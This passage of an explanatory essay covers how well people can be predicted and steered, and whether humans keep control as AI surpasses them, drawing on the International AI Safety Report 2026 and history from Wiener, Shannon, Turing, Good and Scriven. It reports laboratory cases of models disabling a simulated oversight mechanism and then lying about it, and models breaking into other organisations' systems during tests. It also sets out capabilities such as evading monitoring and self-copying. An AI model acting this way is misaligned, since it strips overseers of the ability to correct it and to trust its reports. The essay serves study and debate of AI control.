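# Human predictability and human control when AI systems surpass human capabilities

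## What it means to predict, steer and control people

AI systems now match or beat human experts on many standardised tests in law, chemistry and other subjects, and most specialists expect them to keep improving. If machines outperform people at most tasks, they might also be able to predict and steer people easily, and it is unclear how much control people would then keep over their own affairs. This worry is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

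The worry combines four things that do not always occur together: predicting a choice, knowing what would change it, having the means to change it, and having the authority or power to decide.

Suppose a shopkeeper has a year of till records and can see that one customer buys coffee on most Fridays. He can forecast this Friday's purchase fairly well, which makes him a predictor, meaning a person or machine that states in advance what someone will choose. But he may have no idea what would change the purchase. Perhaps she buys the coffee because her sister visits on Saturdays, and nothing that happens in the shop matters. He can't find this out from the records alone. He would have to run an experiment, such as sending vouchers to a random half of his customers and comparing what the two halves buy. If vouchers work, he may still be unable to offer them, because head office sets the prices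 and won't pay for them. Even if head office agrees to pay, the customer can still read the voucher and decide not to buy. She may also sit on the town council that decides whether the shop can open on Fridays.

When the shopkeeper has both the knowledge and the means, he can steer: he can choose what the customer sees or is offered so that she makes the choice he wants. A little notation shows how far this is from forecasting. Let p₀ be the chance that she buys coffee without a voucher and p₁ the chance that she buys it with one. As long as no vouchers go out, a forecast needs only p₀. Steering depends on the difference, p₁ − p₀. A customer with p₀ = 0.95 is about as predictable as customers get, and for that very reason a voucher can add at most five percentage points. A customer with p₀ = 0.5 is a coin toss to the forecaster, yet the right offer might move her by as much as fifty points.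 (Steering the first customer away from coffee leaves plenty of room, but p₀ gives no hint of what would do it.)

Some evidence suggests that, in practice as well as in theory, a model can be good at one of these abilities and much worse at the other. The evidence comes from digital twins, which are language models meant to answer as a particular real person would after reading data about that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins in one large dataset predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy on average but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects under study, which are the shifts in people's answers that psychologists expect in classic experiments. These were survey tasks, and the results may differ for purchases or votes.

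Power over people doesn't require predicting them either. An official who can revoke the shop's licence doesn't need to know what anyone will buy on Friday. But having one of the four abilities can help someone gain another. Someone who can reliably steer the official hardly needs the official's powers, and much of the argument about advanced AI is about how much control a system could gain this way.

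### Measuring predictability

A model's 72% accuracy in predicting people's answers means very little without two other numbers, the baseline and the test-retest ceiling. The baseline is the accuracy of a simple guess that uses no knowledge of the individual. If 60% of people give the most common answer to a question, someone who always guesses it will be right 60% of the time. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, calculated from how often other respondents chose each answer. The test-retest ceiling is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. If they do so 82% of the time, a predictor working from their earlier answers is unlikely to do much better.

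The model in this example has therefore covered 12 of the 22 points available:

(accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (72 − 60) / (82 − 60) = 12/22 ≈ 55%

The 60% is invented for illustration, but the other two figures are close to real ones. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over several weeks and then answered 88 of them again. Their two sets of answers agreed 81.72% of the time on average, and twins built on the survey reached the 71.7% accuracy mentioned above. Researchers often report the ratio of these two figures, here about 88% of the human benchmark, but this ratio makes the predictions look better than they are. In the example, someone who always guessed the most common answer would reach 60/82, or 73% of the benchmark, without knowing anything about any individual. The choice of baseline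 also matters a great deal. With a baseline of 50%, the same model covers 69% of the distance from the baseline to the human benchmark, but with a baseline of 70% it covers only 17%.

A model's accuracy at predicting people's answers can badly mislead readers when it is reported without a baseline. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a manuscript under review, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models a person's demographic details, such as age, sex and education, and asked for that person's survey answers. Their baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same details. On American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, every model did worse than the table, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tested models given only demographic details and make no claim about models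 with richer information, such as the digital twins.

For yes-or-no questions, Toubia and colleagues gave credit only when a person repeated the same answer. For numerical questions, they gave partial credit equal to one minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range. A person who answers 5 on a seven-point scale and later answers 6 scores 83%. So the 82% ceiling doesn't mean that people gave exactly the same answer 82% of the time. Partial credit also raises the baseline, since a guesser who always says 4 on that scale scores at least 50%.

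A different measure gives a ceiling that looks much lower. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) took 49 items from the same survey, subtracted the average answer to each item, and correlated what remained across the two occasions. The correlation was 0.61. On that paper's model of how people respond, about 61% of the variation in how individuals depart from the average answer is stable, and the rest changes between occasions. Subtracting the average removes what a baseline guess would already capture, so this is probably the better guide to how much can be learned about a particular person.

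Neither number is a hard limit, for two reasons. First, some people change their answers because they have changed their minds, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest agreement as a lower bound on how reliable the answers are. Second, a good predictor can sometimes be right more often than a person repeats her own answer. If someone picks tea over coffee nine times in ten, at random, two of her choices will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a predictor who always says "tea" will be right 90% of the time. The test-retest figure is still useful as a practical ceiling because researchers can measure it.

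### The capability gap

A capability gap is the difference in ability between two parties at a stated task. Researchers often express it in Elo points, a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. The weaker player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. With no gap, each player expects 50%. A player who is 200 points weaker expects about 24%, one who is 400 points weaker expects 1/11, or about 9%, and one who is 800 points weaker expects about 1%. Put another way, every 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten. The formula assumes that one number per player is enough, which fails wherever A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

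The scale measures only results, so a large gap at some contest isn't by itself evidence that the stronger side can predict the weaker side's choices. A grandmaster can be nearly certain of beating a beginner without knowing which losing move the beginner will pick, because he has a good reply to all of them. Being hard to predict therefore doesn't guarantee the weaker side's safety. Chess also starts from a nearly equal position under rules that neither player can change. People and AI systems start from unequal positions, because people currently own the computers and set the AI systems' permissions. A rating from an equal game doesn't measure that advantage.

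The gap between AI and human capabilities also depends on the task. A system can be far ahead of people at one thing and behind them at another, so Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged". On evidence published before December 2025, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Particular failures like these can go out of date within months, but the general unevenness is more durable. Because of it, nobody can infer a system's skill at forecasting or persuading people from its skill at mathematics.

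Superintelligence, the limiting case, is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That goes well beyond what Bengio and colleagues mean by artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all such tasks. Forecasting people and persuading them are both cognitive tasks, so a superintelligence would presumably be better at both than any human. How much better it could forecast them depends largely on how much of the apparent noise in human behaviour is really random, and on what data it has. If the tea drinker really does choose at random, no amount of intelligence will predict her next cup correctly more than 90% of the time. If her lapses into coffee have causes, such as a bad night's sleep, a predictor that can observe those causes could do better.

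### Control, oversight and loss of control

"Control" here can mean the control people have over AI systems, or the control that AI systems or their owners might gain over people. Either can exist without the other. A company may steer its customers with software it fully controls, and people could lose control of an AI system that doesn't direct anyone.

"Loss of control" refers to the first kind. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a broader definition, which requires only that a system depart from its authorised limits so far that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. If the operator is helpless but the company that rents out the computers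 can still shut the system down, that is loss of control under the second definition but not the first. The stricter definition is better for asking whether humans in general, rather than a particular human, keep control.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Control acts before or during a system's operation, at the level of the machinery and the people running it, to prevent failures. Oversight either works at the level of management and policy or comes after the event, and much of it consists of finding failures, fixing them and giving people incentives to avoid the next one.

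Suppose the shopkeeper hands his pricing over to software. A rule that blocks any price above a fixed cap is control, and his monthly reading of the price log is oversight. If he finds mistakes in the log but only the software's vendor can correct them, he has oversight without control, and customers will keep paying the wrong prices. This is why Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent harm only where some form of control is also in place. Control needs either limits set in advance or a person who can judge events quickly enough as they unfold, and even a person whose approval the system requires may in practice approve decisions without judging them. Oversight needs someone who understands the system well enough to notice that it has failed, and a large capability gap makes it doubtful that anyone can.

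Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Predicting people and steering them both come under the first condition. The seven capabilities listed there include persuasion, "theory of mind" (the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning), and an AI system's ability to evade monitoring and to make and maintain copies of itself. Means and authority come mostly under the third condition, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. On this account, an AI system that could predict and steer people perfectly would still be some way short of escaping control if its developers gave it little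 access and few permissions, unless it persuaded someone to give it more.

All of this concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, where people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. Passive loss doesn't require an AI that can predict or outwit anyone.

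Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to active loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. These signs came largely from laboratory experiments. In one, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often lost track of their progress, and no model could dependably carry out the key steps of copying itself to new machines. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, they reported. Some considered it implausible, while others took human extinction seriously as an outcome.

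The Korea Times was still citing that judgement in September 2026, in *AI industry debate*. But the judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, so it does not reflect the disclosures of July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It now deserves less weight as a guide to what the newest systems can do than it did in February.

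## The first machines that predicted people, and the first warnings, 1940 to 1965

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build a machine that predicted people long before he warned about machines. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his help, as Galison recounts in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994). He was soon working on anti-aircraft fire. A heavy shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, and a plane flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than a mile in that time, so gunners had to aim at where the pilot was going to be.

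### Predicting a pilot

Existing aiming devices assumed that the plane would keep flying straight. Wiener hoped to do better by learning from the plane's recent movements. He treated pilot and plane as one system whose past positions carried some information about its future ones. He didn't try to work out what the pilot was thinking, or to separate the pilot's habits from gusts of wind or quirks of the aircraft.

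Wiener's *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) sets out the procedure. He took a recorded flight and measured how strongly the plane's movement at one moment went with its movement one second later, two seconds later and so on. These figures are called autocorrelations. He then used them to choose weights for the last ten seconds of positions:

predicted x(t + 20) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + … + w₁₀x(t − 10)

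Here x is one coordinate of the plane's position and t is time in seconds. The weights are chosen to minimize the average squared error. The method works only if the autocorrelations stay much the same from one stretch of flight to the next. As Wiener said, whether they do was a question of fact.

Before Wiener had suitable flight records, his engineer, Julian Bigelow, built a substitute. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow deliberately made the controls awkward, so that they set the second spot's speed instead of its position and gave the hand a false feel of its movement. Nobody could follow the light accurately, so the operator kept making and correcting errors, and the predictor had to forecast the resulting motion. Wiener reported "a very significant degree of prediction" but gave no figures. In an interview also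 called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Najafi and Galison (2003) describe officials who found the machine's predictions uncanny. But it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot did little to help predict another.

Late in 1942 Wiener tried the method on two test flights from Camp Davis, an Army base in North Carolina. His baseline was a rule of thumb, the memory-point method, which draws a line from the plane's position ten seconds ago through its present position and extends it:

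predicted x(t + 20) = x(t) + 2[x(t) − x(t − 10)]

He counted a hit whenever a prediction fell within 40 yards of the plane.

| Test | Method | Hits, flight 303 | Hits, flight 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Statistical | 43 | 48 |
| December 1942 | Memory point | 41 | 53 |
| January 1943 | Statistical | 23 | 49 |
| January 1943 | Memory point | 22 | 55 |

In December the weights came from flight 303, so flight 304 was the fair test, and the baseline did better on it. In January Wiener used both flights and more than ten seconds of past data, but the baseline still scored more hits, 77 to 72.

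Part of the trouble was that the method minimised squared error instead of maximising hits. In the December test on flight 303, its predictions were closer to the plane than the baseline's 67% of the time, and it considerably reduced the worst errors. But a shell that bursts 100 yards from a plane is usually wasted, just like one that bursts a mile away, so reducing the large misses produced few extra hits. Wiener knew this, but he could find no manageable mathematics for maximising hits.

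Wiener's approach had seemed uncanny at predicting two seconds ahead, but at twenty seconds it added nothing useful to a rule of thumb. He thought the main reason was that a plane has a good chance of changing its pattern of flight within 20 seconds, whether or not the pilot means it to. He concluded that gunners were already much closer than he had expected to the best that any imaginable apparatus could do. Two flights are thin support for such a broad claim, and Wiener himself wrote that designing a predictor would take records of tens and probably hundreds.

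Neither flight involved a pilot under fire. Wiener judged that prediction was not worth attempting against a pilot deliberately evading fire above 10,000 feet, because the pilot would turn too sharply while the shell was in the air. The committee that circulated his report added that if gunners became deadly against straight flight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. A good enough predictor would therefore have changed the behaviour it depended on. The device was never used in combat, according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*.

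### Matching pennies

Najafi and Galison explain that Wiener came to distinguish two kinds of opponent. Nature may be hard to understand but doesn't change its rules to fool the physicist, while a human enemy can bluff and switch strategy. The game of matching pennies is a very simple version of the contest against a human enemy. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then show their coins. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The first player is a predictor, and the second is an avoider, meaning a person who wants above all not to be correctly predicted.

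Suppose the loser pays the winner one coin. A predictor that is right with probability a wins a coin with probability a and loses one with probability 1 − a, so its average winnings per play are

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Random guessing gives a = 0.5 and wins nothing on average. An accuracy of 60% wins 0.2 coins per play, or 20 coins in 100 plays. Luck matters in short games, since a machine that guesses at random will still win 60 or more plays out of 100 about 3% of the time. (An avoider who really does choose at random holds any predictor to zero on average, though people may find that hard to do.)

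In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine to play this game against their colleagues. The abstract of Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, gives a commercial motive. A machine that could adjust itself might be valuable to telephone companies, because they serve many people whose needs keep changing. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*, reconstructed the rules of both machines and ran them as software.

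Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, wins a play when it matches its opponent's choice. Before each play, it sorts the situation by whether it won or lost the play before last, whether it then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it won or lost the last play. It keeps a separate memory for each of the eight possible combinations.

One part of that memory is a counter that runs from −3 to +3. After each play, SEER adds one if repeating its previous choice would have won and subtracts one if changing would have won, so a positive count favours repeating. The limits reduce the influence of older plays. Suppose repeating has been right twenty times in a row in some state, and then the opponent's habit reverses. A counter without limits would stand at 20 and take 21 plays to turn negative, but SEER's would stand at 3 and take four.

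The rest of the memory records whether SEER won or lost on its last two visits to the state, which determines how likely it is to follow the counter. If it won both times, it follows the counter. If it won once, it follows the counter with odds of three to one. If it lost both times, it chooses at random, which also avoids giving its opponent a pattern to exploit.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory. It had the same eight states, but based them on the player's wins, losses and changes instead of its own. For each state, it stored only whether the player had repeated or changed her choice the last two times that state came up. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that she would do it again and played to match. Otherwise it played at random.

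An example is a player who keeps her coin as it is after a win and turns it over after a loss. In the table, W and L mark her wins and losses, and S and D mark whether she chose the same face as before or a different one.

| Play | State | Her earlier choices in this state | Machine | Player | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Tails (random) | Heads | W |
| 2 | – | – | Heads (random) | Heads | L |
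| 3 | W, S, L | none | Heads (random) | Tails | W |
| 4 | L, D, W | none | Tails (random) | Tails | L |
| 5 | W, S, L | D | Tails (random) | Heads | W |
| 6 | L, D, W | S | Heads (random) | Heads | L |
| 7 | W, S, L | D, D | Tails (predicted) | Tails | L |

Before the seventh play, she has just won, kept the same face and lost, for the third time. She switched faces after the first two times, and she last showed heads, so the machine plays tails and matches her. Had she kept heads, the machine would have lost. Its memory for that state would then have read D, S, and it would have gone back to guessing whenever that state came up.

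How accurate can such a short memory be? Suppose that in every state she does her usual thing with probability q, whatever she did before. The machine's two memories both show her habit with probability q², and both show the exception with probability (1 − q)². The rest of the time it guesses and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

q² × q + (1 − q)² × (1 − q) + 2q(1 − q) × ½ = q² + (1 − q)²

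This equals her test-retest figure for choices made in the same state. If her habits are as strong as the tea drinker's (q = 0.9), the machine wins 64 coins in 100 plays, while a predictor given her habits in advance would win 80. Shannon's machine wins less because a single exception is enough to disrupt its predictions, but it can detect a new habit after only two visits to a state.

That quickness may be why Shannon's machine won when the two met. After arguing about which was better, their builders connected them through an umpire machine and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, which Hagelbarger attributed to its agility. If those figures are percentages of plays, it gained about ten coins every 100 plays. Breazu and colleagues got almost the same result in ten simulated games. After 100 plays, Shannon's machine was ahead in all ten, by an average of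 55.8 to 44.2. SEER had been ahead in three of them after 50 plays, probably because neither machine yet had enough data to predict well. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a predictor without the old machines' memory limits. It finds the longest run of recent plays that has occurred earlier in the game and predicts that the same play will follow again. Over 200 plays, it beat SEER by about 113 to 87 and Shannon's machine by about 114 to 86.

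All of these scores measure how predictable the machines were. SEER follows fixed rules, and when it has won twice in a state it does exactly what its counter indicates, so its play has a pattern that an opponent can find. The evidence about people is much weaker. Breazu and colleagues played their predictor against some people and say that it usually won, as the original machines had, but they played too few games to support a conclusion and published no scores. Machines built from a few relays could probably find patterns in the play of some engineers at Bell Laboratories, but it is unclear how large the machines' advantage was and over whom.

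### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Both machines used a method that Alan Turing had described in more general terms in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). Turing proposed a machine that would make a choice by looking up similar situations in its memory, finding what it chose then and how things turned out, and choosing accordingly. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and in time it might work out better rules for weighing its own experience.

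Turing predicted that once this method had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Before his "therefore," Turing gave reasons to think that machines would become more capable than people, but he didn't explain why greater capability would bring control, or why the machines would use it that way. Later writers have tried to supply the missing steps. Turing may not have meant the passage as a finished argument. According to *Irony with a Point*, he was concerned with the emotional response to intelligent machines, especially among intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He told them that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

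Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) gives a reason for worry that applies even if machines are no cleverer than people. People control things by feedback: they notice what is happening, work out what it means and act. If a machine finishes its task faster than they can understand it, their criticism may come long after it could have helped. An off switch doesn't solve this, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory whose program maximises production. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

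Put as a condition, people can correct a machine only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want.

Wiener also returned to prediction. Standard game theory advised a player to assume that the opponent would make the best possible reply. Wiener argued that Nelson won his battles by ignoring that advice and acting on what he knew of his actual enemies, who had little experience at sea. A chess player can likewise study an opponent's past games and play to that person's habits. Such knowledge is an advantage in a contest, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on it, because the bottle factory can ruin its owner without predicting anything he does.

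Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their designers was a checkers program at IBM. The program weighted features of a position, such as the number of pieces, and adjusted those weights according to which ones had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the main passage, preserved in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, barring malfunctions, puts out nothing that people have not put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

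Samuel was right that he had written every rule in his program, including the rule for adjusting its weights. But he had not chosen the resulting weights or the moves that beat him. His phrase "subsidiary intentions" can cover these too only if a programmer may intend things he never thought of.

Even if all of Samuel's claims are true, Wiener's point about speed still holds. The bottle factory carries out only its owner's intention, and he still goes bankrupt. Correcting a machine in time requires the same thing whether its purpose came from a programmer or from a will of its own. Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop wishes, and Turing's forecast arguably needs such an answer, but it doesn't address the fear that people will find out too late what they have asked for.

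Samuel could have made a better reply by pointing out that the owner could have capped the stock, checked the warehouse every month, or kept the factory under manual control. This limits Wiener's argument, since speed is dangerous only where the damage is hard to undo and nobody has set a suitable limit beforehand. Samuel's program could beat him at any speed without doing harm, and he could always switch it off. But someone has to foresee what might go wrong to set the right limit, and Wiener thought that learning machines would make this harder because their designers would lose track of how they reached their conclusions. This was hardly a problem with SEER, whose whole memory was eight counters and a record of sixteen results, but it becomes more serious as machines get larger.

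In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. That accusation does not answer Wiener, because choosing a bad purpose for a machine is a human failing and he had warned about it. Samuel's claim that the fears were unjustified has some support, since two decades had passed without the disasters Wiener feared. But Samuel also observed that computers had mostly been used to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was still not fully realised. Few machines had therefore been in a position to do what Wiener described.

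### Good's condition

By 1962 the British statistician I. J. Good was tired of hearing that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he called this a cliché that had helped explain early computers to beginners but was becoming less convincing. His example was a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image and shows that the two are congruent. Good thought some computer proofs were better than anything the programmers would have come up with.

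Good then sketched how machines might overtake scientists. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, by which Good meant one far faster than any before. The argument assumes that no limit on machine intelligence would prevent this, which Good thought more likely than not. He guessed that it would happen in 1978.

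His remedy at this stage was to have, sooner or later, only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to join together, which he saw as a possible route to world government.

Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it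 under control.

That condition requires more than obedience, because people would depend on the machine itself to tell them how to restrain it, when they may be unable to check what it says. On Samuel's view, a machine has no will to resist with, so no one would need to make it docile. Wiener doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He compared it to a clever Greek slave who, he thought, must often have dominated his duller Roman master. The analogy is weak evidence about machines, since the slave had his own interests before he was enslaved and a machine might have none. But Wiener's other argument applies even to a perfectly docile machine. The machine would still have to explain the danger before the harm was done, and people would have to understand the explanation quickly enough to act on it.

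## Whether a person can defeat a predictor on purpose, 1964 to the present

Shannon's machine won by finding habits in its opponents' play. A person who knows that a machine is looking for her habits can try to break them. In the 1960s, philosophers began to ask whether an avoider, someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about anything else, can always succeed.

### Scriven's argument

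In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person can defeat a predictor on purpose in some situations. He had made the argument by May 1963, when the philosopher Patrick Suppes commented on it at a meeting in Ohio. Suppes's comments were published as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964).

Scriven started from predictions that defeat themselves. An insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The driver realises that the agent expects another crash, takes more care and never has one. The agent announced no forecast, but his refusal gave it away. Scriven then considered an avoider who gets no such hint and has to work out the prediction for herself. He set three conditions:

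1. She chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than any difference between the options.
3. She knows what information the predictor has about her, and she can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will turn left. She can work this out too, so she turns right. The information has then implied something false, which true information can't do. By the same reasoning, the information can't imply that she will turn right. Scriven concluded that no amount of true information about her implies which way she will turn.

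The predictor can't succeed by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider duplicates the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final answer. The argument isn't specific to humans, since a programmer could easily give a computer the same contrary motive. Scriven didn't deny that the avoider's choice has causes. He thought that someone could in principle explain it exactly afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it.

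### The Compatibility Premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. Scriven made sure that the avoider could finish her calculation, but his proof also needs the predictor to be able to finish. A predictor that runs out of time merely has too little computing power for this avoider, and a bigger machine might succeed. Each side's task grows with the other's, because the predictor has to allow for the avoider's calculation and the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that both can finish when facing each other the Compatibility Premise, and they could find no reason to accept it.

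Some invented numbers show how it can fail. Let P and A be the steps of calculation available to the predictor and the avoider. Suppose the predictor needs twice as many steps as the avoider has, and the avoider needs 1.5 times as many as the predictor has. Both can finish only if

P ≥ 2A and A ≥ 1.5P

Together these require P ≥ 3P, which is impossible for any positive number of steps. What happens instead depends on who has more:

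| Predictor has | Avoider has | Predictor needs | Avoider needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 450 | Only the predictor finishes, and it predicts her correctly |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 150 | Only the avoider finishes, and she escapes |
| 150 | 100 | 200 | 225 | Neither finishes, and both have to guess |

More generally, if the predictor needs *a* steps to reproduce each step of the avoider's calculation, and the avoider needs *b* steps to reproduce each of the predictor's, both can finish only if *ab* ≤ 1. At least one of them would therefore have to reproduce the other's calculation in no more steps than the other took. Lewis and Richardson took Scriven's own proof as a reason to think that the two never both finish. If a predictor with true information and faultless reasoning reaches an answer, that answer must be right, but if the avoider also finishes, the same answer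 must be wrong.

Lewis and Richardson thought the premise was easy to miss because the claim that both sides could in principle do enough calculation sounds harmless but is ambiguous. It may mean only that every avoider can be predicted by some possible predictor, and that every predictor can be evaded by some possible avoider. They accepted both claims, but neither implies that there is an avoider whom no predictor could predict, which Scriven needed. Similarly, the fact that every whole number has a larger one doesn't imply that there is a largest number. In the example, an avoider with 200 steps evades a predictor with 100, but a predictor with 400 can predict her. She would need 600 steps to evade that one, and a predictor with 1,200 could then predict her.

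Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem that every suitable system of mathematics leaves some formula unprovable, however much anyone strengthens it. He said that each increase in knowledge about people similarly makes some new predictions impossible. The comparison fairly describes the claim that every predictor has some avoider who can evade it, but Scriven wanted to establish a stronger claim.

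Lewis and Richardson considered whether Scriven could save his argument by giving the avoider unlimited computing power and letting her put off her choice until she has finished calculating. They replied that the predictor could then have unlimited power too. If either side finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither side ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

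A person who tries to defeat a predictor by duplicating its prediction and then acting differently will fail against a much faster machine, because she can't compute the prediction in time. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that one agent needs only slightly more computing power than another to predict it, provided it has the necessary information. A fast machine that knows little about someone may still predict her badly. But if the predictor has records about her that she has never seen, she can't duplicate its calculation even if she is just as fast.

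### Predictions that the avoider can see

An avoider who sees the prediction doesn't need to calculate it. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability. Takács illustrates it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* with a box that has a red bulb and a blue bulb. A supercomputer has complete information about the box and the laws of physics. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to record which bulb it predicts will light at noon. A simple circuit, the "Negator", detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb, so the computer is always wrong, however powerful it is.

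Philosophers disagree about what causes the paradox. Takács sides with Victor Gijsbers, who traces it to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. On this view, even a predictor outside the physical universe would fail. Takács adds that people can't predict their own choices, because learning the prediction changes the brain it was based on.

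Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the paradox arises even when everything is decidable. The computer may correctly predict which bulb will light, but it can't reveal the prediction without making it false. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further, arguing that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

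Rummens's account seems more useful for predicting people. Turing's proof concerns a program that must give the right answer about every possible program, however long that program runs. A person who has to choose by noon can do only a limited amount of thinking, and a fast enough computer with the right information could work through all of it first. If she doesn't see the prediction, she has nothing to defy. Aaronson suggests sealing it in an envelope that she opens only after choosing, to prove that the computer had predicted her choice.

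To profit from its forecasts, though, a predictor usually has to act on them, and this can reveal them, as the insurance agent's refusal did. Scriven therefore advised a predictor with secret information about an opponent to save it until a lot is at stake, because using it will probably put the opponent on guard.

A person who always did the opposite of what others predicted would be easy to steer between two options. Anyone could get her to turn left by predicting that she would turn right, just as whoever presses the Negator's buttons can light whichever bulb they like. With more options, a prediction gives less control because it determines only what she won't do. To escape both prediction and steering, she needs a way of choosing that doesn't depend on the prediction.

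### Choosing at random

One way to defeat a predictor is to use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. This takes almost no calculation, so a person can do it however powerful the predictor is.

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites, worth 3 and 1. An attacker strikes one of them, and the defender loses its value if it is unguarded. If the attacker can predict where the guard will be, the defender loses at least 1, and he keeps the loss to 1 by always guarding the more valuable site. Now suppose he guards that site with probability q. His expected loss is

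3(1 − q) if the attacker strikes the valuable site
q if the attacker strikes the other site

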